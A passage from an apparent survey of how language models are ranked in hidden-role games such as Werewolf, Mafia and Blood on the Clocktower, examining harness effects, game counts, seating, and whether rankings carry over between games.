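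Models would be harder to rank at Werewolf than at chess. The chess ratings of the 39 models cover more than 1,600 points, so many pairs are easy to settle. The eight Werewolf models cover only 151. A scheduler can still rank closely matched models, but it needs more games for each pair. In Plomecka and colleagues' simulations, halving the spread in skill and raising the maximum from 40 games per pair to 100 increased the average number played from about 11 to about 30. The Werewolf ratings are less than half as spread out as the ratings in that simulation.

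In a game with several different models, the scheduler would also have to choose the line-up and assign roles, because past games may show clearly which of two models is stronger when one of them plays a werewolf but leave it uncertain when that model plays the seer.

### What more games cannot fix

More games reduce random error but not bias. Suppose a badly worded prompt lowers a model's win rate from 55% to 50%. After 100 games, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the confidence interval will probably still include 55%. After 10,000 games, the margin is about 1 point, and the interval will almost certainly exclude 55%. The larger test measures more precisely how the model plays with the bad prompt.

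Game Arena's harness update shows how much a harness can affect a model's rating. Before the update, the interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5's rating across ten games was −11 to 11, and afterwards it was 88 to 102. Plomecka and colleagues based both ratings on thousands of games, but neither interval accounted for variation between harnesses.

A rating also depends on the opponents. GPT-5.5's rating fell from 311 (302 to 319) to 284 (277 to 290) when 16 new models joined the leaderboard, even though its model version and harness stayed the same. Plomecka and colleagues held the average rating of the 15 unchanged models constant, so GPT-5.5 fell even relative to them. More games against the original opponents would have made its old rating more precise, but would not have predicted how it would do against the new models.

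A Werewolf model may do well because its usual opponents believe anyone who confidently claims to be the seer. Thousands more games against the same opponents would confirm its high win rate, but only games against different opponents would show whether a more sceptical group would vote it out on the first day.

Game Arena stopped scheduling six older models in early October 2026, before several new ones arrived, so 293 of the possible pairings in its ten games never took place. The leaderboard can still compare those models through common opponents, but nobody can check the result by having them play each other unless the old models return.

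## Whether a ranking in one game holds in another

Even a precise Werewolf ranking doesn't show whether the same model would win at Avalon. The testbeds differ in their games, team composition, speaking order and method of scoring wins. The table lists the main testbeds that ranked models, along with a 2025 competition in which developers entered agents in a version of Mafia, described in *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026).

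| Testbed (game) | Seats | Who fills them | Turn-taking | Score | Games | Top | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AvalonBench (Avalon) | 5 | One model, four bots | Fixed order | Win rate | 10–30 per setting | GPT-3.5, of two | 2023 |
| Werewolf Arena (Werewolf) | 8 | Whole teams | Bidding | Win rate | 100 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 |
| Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (Among Us) | 7 | Mixed table | Steps and meetings | Two Elo ratings | 2,054 | No overall rating | 2025 |
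| Foaster (Werewolf) | 6 | Whole teams | Three rounds a day | Elo by side | 210 | GPT-5 | 2025 |
| Costa and Vicente (Mini-Mafia) | 4 | Models set by role | Random order | Score by role | 14,000 | DeepSeek V3.1, as mafioso | 2025 |
| *MINDGAMES* (Secret Mafia) | 6 | Competing agents | Day discussion | TrueSkill | 882 in final | RLGaming; Phoebus | 2025 |
| Clocktower Radio (Blood on the Clocktower) | 8 | Whole teams, mirrored | Shuffled order | Bradley–Terry | 1,560 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | May 2026 |
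| *SocialGym* (six hidden-role games) | 4–6 | Whole teams | Varies | Bradley–Terry | 1,620 | GPT-5 mini | 2026 |
| Game Arena (Werewolf) | 8 | Mixed table | Rotating order | Equilibrium rating | 31,472 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Sept 2026 |
| Patel (Blood on the Clocktower) | – | Whole teams | Speech and whispers | Elo | 386 | GPT-6 Astra | Nov 2026 |

No model ranks first in more than one row, but this is weak evidence that rankings don't carry over, because most of the testbeds tested different models. Projects that test the same models in several games provide better evidence.

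### Ten models in 18 games

In *SocialGym*, three OpenAI models and seven small open ones played 18 competitive games in five categories. None of the ten was a leading model in 2026. The categories were hidden-role games, social strategy games (players with no secret roles vote each other out), normal-form games (short repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma), bluffing games such as Liar's Dice, and economic games. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all 18 games, then a separate one to each category.

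The table compares the resulting rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The last three figures in the right-hand column are calculated from the published ratings.

| Category | Games | Correlation with the order from all 18 games | Correlation with the hidden-role order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role | 6 | 0.96 | – |
| Social strategy | 2 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
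| Normal-form | 4 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Bluffing | 4 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Economic | 2 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The ranking from the six hidden-role games alone put 42 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order as the ranking from all 18 games. It clearly separated 35 pairs, all in the same order as the full ranking, which clearly separated 38. This agreement is partly circular, because the hidden-role games supply 43% of all the games played. The right-hand column avoids this by comparing categories that share no games. The hidden-role order carries over well to games of voting and alliances, but much less to the other categories.

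The economic games are the only ones whose ranking of the models is unrelated to the overall ranking. They separate GPT-5 mini from each of the other nine models but don't separate any other pair. Those nine are rated within 64 points of each other, and Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model and last overall, comes second in them. With ratings this close, one model's place can greatly change the correlation with the overall ranking. If Qwen3-1.7B had come last and the others had kept their order, the correlation would have been 0.48.

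Noise probably doesn't fully explain why the ranking in economic games differs from the overall ranking. The researchers split the economic games into random halves to measure how consistent the ranking was within that category. They estimated that if noise were the only difference between the economic and overall rankings, their correlation would be about 0.82.

The two economic games also produce different rankings. In Bargaining, two players divide ten tokens in each round, and the one with more at the end wins. GPT-5 mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half, though these added more to its opponent's total than to its own. It won 56% of its games, while GPT-4o, which rejected most such offers, won 76%. In Bohnanza, a card-trading game, GPT-5 mini earned about four times as many coins as GPT-4o. The category's ranking mostly reflects Bohnanza, because a four-player game of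 Bohnanza produces six pairwise results and a game of Bargaining produces only one.

The strong agreement between hidden-role and social strategy games may not hold for leading models. The ten models in this test differ widely in general ability, and their hidden-role ratings correlate at 0.81 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, an exam of knowledge and reasoning. Such a group will finish in much the same order in any two games that reward general ability. Models that are closer in ability could easily rank differently from one game to the next.

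### Disagreement among hidden-role games

Even with these ten models, rankings sometimes differ between hidden-role games. In Undercover, most players receive one secret word and a minority receives a similar one. Everyone describes their word without knowing which group they are in. In Insider, players find a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions, while one of them, the Insider, already knows it and tries to steer the group without being noticed. The table shows how often players on the majority side voted for a hidden opponent.

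| Model | Werewolf | Undercover | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 77% | 99% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 88% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65% | 75% | 19% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16% | 38% | 75% |
| Random vote | 39–43% | 33–44% | 25% |

Across all ten models, the published voting figures for Werewolf and Undercover correlate at 0.99, but those for Werewolf and Insider correlate at −0.06.

Qwen3-1.7B did well at Insider because it asked bad questions. Only 16% of its questions got a "yes", so the group made little progress toward finding the word. Everyone loses if nobody finds it, so the Insider had to name it. In 80% of these games the Insider was the only player to guess correctly, which made the Insider easy to spot. GPT-5 mini's players found the word together, so a correct guess didn't reveal the Insider. A model's voting accuracy in Insider therefore depends on the clues left by its earlier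 play, and a model that asks worse questions can vote more accurately.

Removing all discussion from Werewolf changed the ranking of models less than switching from Werewolf to Insider changed their ranking by votes. The researchers replayed 270 deals of Werewolf without the daytime debate, and the new ranking correlated at 0.91 with the original. However, the gap between the first and last models shrank from 725 points to 232, and GPT-5 mini's villages won 30% of their games instead of 96%. Switching from bidding to a fixed speaking order is a much smaller change, so it may also affect the gaps between models more than their order, though models of similar strength would change places more easily.

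### Werewolf, chess and poker on Game Arena

Game Arena compares stronger models. All eight models in its Werewolf ranking also played chess, and the top three are the same in both games: Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are fourth and fifth at Werewolf but have the two lowest chess ratings of the eight, 236 and 189. GPT-5 mini, which is last at Werewolf, has a chess rating of 525.

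The two orders have a Spearman correlation of 0.62. Eight models ranked at random in both games would agree at least that well about 6% of the time, so this is suggestive evidence that the order partly carries over. The Claude models' drop is much less likely to be luck, since Opus 4.5 is rated 289 points below GPT-5 mini in chess and should score only about 16% against it.

A different model led in poker. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ranked ten models at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, with GPT-5.2 first and Gemini 3 Pro Preview eighth. Each pair of models played 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000. With that many hands, Gemini's fall from first place to eighth probably isn't all due to luck.

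Gemini 3 Pro Preview holds the same rank in Werewolf as in chess but a very different one in poker, even though Werewolf and poker both depend on hidden information and chess does not. A model can therefore rank very differently in two games that are described as testing similar skills. In poker, models have no chance to persuade anyone in words. They are also prompted to play a theoretically sound strategy by default and to depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. To help them find those habits, the harness shows them both players' cards after every hand.

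The scoring differs too. The poker score is the average number of big blinds (a fixed forced bet) won per 100 hands, so the size of a win counts. Suppose a model beats seven opponents by 2 big blinds per 100 hands and loses to the other two by 40. Its average is about −7, but a rating based on wins and losses would place it near the top. Ranking the poker players by matches won would show how much of Gemini 3 Pro Preview's low rank comes from the scoring.

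### The Secret Mafia competition

The NeurIPS 2025 competition ranked whole agents, each a model with its prompts, memory and any extra training. Seventy-six teams entered 944 agents across four games. In its hidden-role game, Secret Mafia, two mafia members face a doctor, a detective and two villagers. The open stage had 399 agents, and 55 played in the final. The Efficient division allowed only open models of up to about 9 billion parameters, while the Unlimited division allowed any model.

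The organizers used TrueSkill, which estimates each agent's strength and how uncertain that estimate is. Every agent starts with an estimated strength of 25 and an uncertainty of about 8.3, which shrinks as the agent plays.

| Division | Team | Rating | Model | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | RLGaming | 27.2 | Qwen3-8B | Memory, written deductions and extra training |
| Efficient | Tungsten | 23.8 | Qwen3-8B | Private reasoning kept out of public speech |
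| Efficient | Odyssean | 18.4 | Qwen3-8B | Training on a larger model's reasoning |
| Unlimited | Phoebus | 13.9 | GPT-5 mini | Review before acting, a record of alliances, choice of tone |
| Unlimited | CerebrAI | 7.8 | GPT-5 | Separate steps for guessing, checking and spotting lies |
| Unlimited | RLGaming | 3.2 | GPT-5 nano | Estimates of each player's role, lessons from self-play |

The two divisions' ratings aren't comparable because their agents faced different opponents. CerebrAI's agent won 41 of its 50 games, yet its rating was far below the starting value of 25.

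In the Unlimited division, Phoebus, an agent built on GPT-5 mini, finished above CerebrAI, which was built on GPT-5. In Foaster's Werewolf test, where both models used the same harness, GPT-5 was 319 points ahead of GPT-5 mini. Phoebus's extra modules may have compensated for its weaker model, but its higher rank could also be due to luck, since CerebrAI's rating had an uncertainty of 3 points and Phoebus's was probably about as uncertain.

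Better prompts raised the win rate of RLGaming's Efficient agent from 21.7% to 25.0%, but adding a memory and written guesses about each player's role then lowered it to 16.7%. After RLGaming trained the model on games played by the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the same design won 45.0% of its games. Tungsten also found that memory hurt an untrained Qwen3-8B. A small untrained model might therefore rank lower in a harness with a complicated memory than in a simpler one.

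Wang and colleagues warn that the Secret Mafia ranking mostly reflects which agents survived other players' mistakes. The game removes a player who makes two invalid votes in a row. RLGaming's Efficient agent made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but other players made them in 129, and 61 of its games ended because an opponent forfeited. Phoenix made errors in 111 of its 132 games. Games cut short by errors lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the usual 8 to 12. Following the rules reliably is a strength, but winning because opponents make errors requires little deduction or deceit.

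The competition doesn't show whether success at Secret Mafia carries over to other games, because teams entered separate agents for it. Teams used the same agents across the other three games. In the Efficient division, In2AI's agent had the highest rating in Colonel Blotto, a game of dividing troops between battlefields, and in a three-player prisoner's dilemma. In Codenames, a team word game, it was rated 26.6, behind RLGaming's 28.2.

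### Copies and strangers

The mix of models in a game can change a ranking even when the rules stay the same. Two copies of a model are likely to reason alike, so as werewolves they may settle on the same victim or cover story without explaining it to each other. A partner running on another model may expect something else. Copies can also hurt each other, as Foaster's werewolves did when they defended themselves in almost the same words. If all the villagers are copies of one model and one of them falls for a lie, the others may well fall for it too.

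Take two invented models. As a werewolf, A wins 55% of games with a copy as its partner and 40% with any other partner. B wins 48% with either. In whole-team matches, A ranks first, with 55% to B's 48%. At a mixed table with eight models dealt at random, a werewolf's partner is a copy only one time in eight, so A wins

1/8 × 55% + 7/8 × 40% = 41.9%

B still wins 48% of games and now ranks first. Both rankings are correct, but the first suits someone who plans to run several copies of one model together, and the second someone whose model will work with unfamiliar partners.

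A direct test would have the same models play the same game with both kinds of seating. None of the projects in the opening table appears to have published one. The closest result comes from *SocialGym*, where GPT-5 mini's werewolves won 89% of games against other models but only 37% in self-play. The werewolves' partner was a copy of the same model in both cases, so the drop comes from facing a stronger village and isn't evidence about teamwork. Ranking models by self-play can therefore mislead. By werewolf win rate in self-play, GPT-5 mini would come last of the ten models and Gemma 3 12B, with 90%, would come first.

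Game Arena's released Werewolf logs would allow a partial test. If the eight models fill the seats equally often, both werewolves are the same model in about 3,900 of the 31,472 games, or roughly 490 for each model. Comparing those games with the rest would show whether some models play better beside a copy of themselves, though each model's win rate in those games would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The same test isn't possible for villages, because all six members would be the same model in only about one game.

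Game Arena now uses both kinds of seating. Different models share a team in Werewolf, while one model fills each team in Plomecka and colleagues' word game and coin game. A model that cooperates poorly with other models could therefore do well in those two games and badly at Werewolf, even if it is otherwise equally good at all three.

### Models in more than one ranking

A model's place also depends on which other models took part. GPT-5 mini is first of ten in *SocialGym*, fifth of seven in Foaster's ranking and last of eight in Game Arena's. It didn't necessarily play worse in the last two rankings, where its opponents were much stronger. A fairer comparison uses only the models that appear in both rankings being compared.

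| Rankings compared | Shared models, in the first ranking's order | Order in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Game Arena's Werewolf and Foaster | Grok 4, GPT-5 mini | Same |
| Game Arena's Werewolf and Clocktower Radio | GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5 mini | Same |
| Game Arena's Werewolf and its ten-game leaderboard | Gemini 3 Flash Preview, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini | Same |
| Clocktower Radio and Patel | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | Opposite |

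The first and last rows each have only two shared models, which is too few to judge whether the rankings agree, because unrelated rankings would put two models in the same order half the time. In both rows, at least one ranking also has a gap between the models small enough to be due to chance.

The agreement between Game Arena's Werewolf ratings and Clocktower Radio is the most useful, because Clocktower Radio uses a different game, seating and harness. In both, GPT-5.2 ranks above Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4.1 Fast above GPT-5 mini, whichever of the reported reasoning settings is used. Two rankings of three models would agree by chance one time in six. GPT-5.2 leads GPT-5 mini by 313 points on Clocktower Radio at medium effort and by 122 in Game Arena's Werewolf Elo ratings. Part of the wider gap on Clocktower Radio is probably due to its whole-team matches, in which a stronger model improves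 every seat on its team.

The ten-game leaderboard doesn't include Werewolf, so its agreement with the Werewolf ranking isn't circular. But of the four models in both rankings, the first two have almost the same score on the leaderboard, and the last two are close together. Only the gap between the two pairs is clear, and a random order would put the same two models on top one time in six.

GPT-5 mini is a small, cheap model, so its low place in the second and third rows is expected. These matches suggest that a much stronger model stays ahead in a new game, but they are weaker evidence that the order of the leading models carries over.
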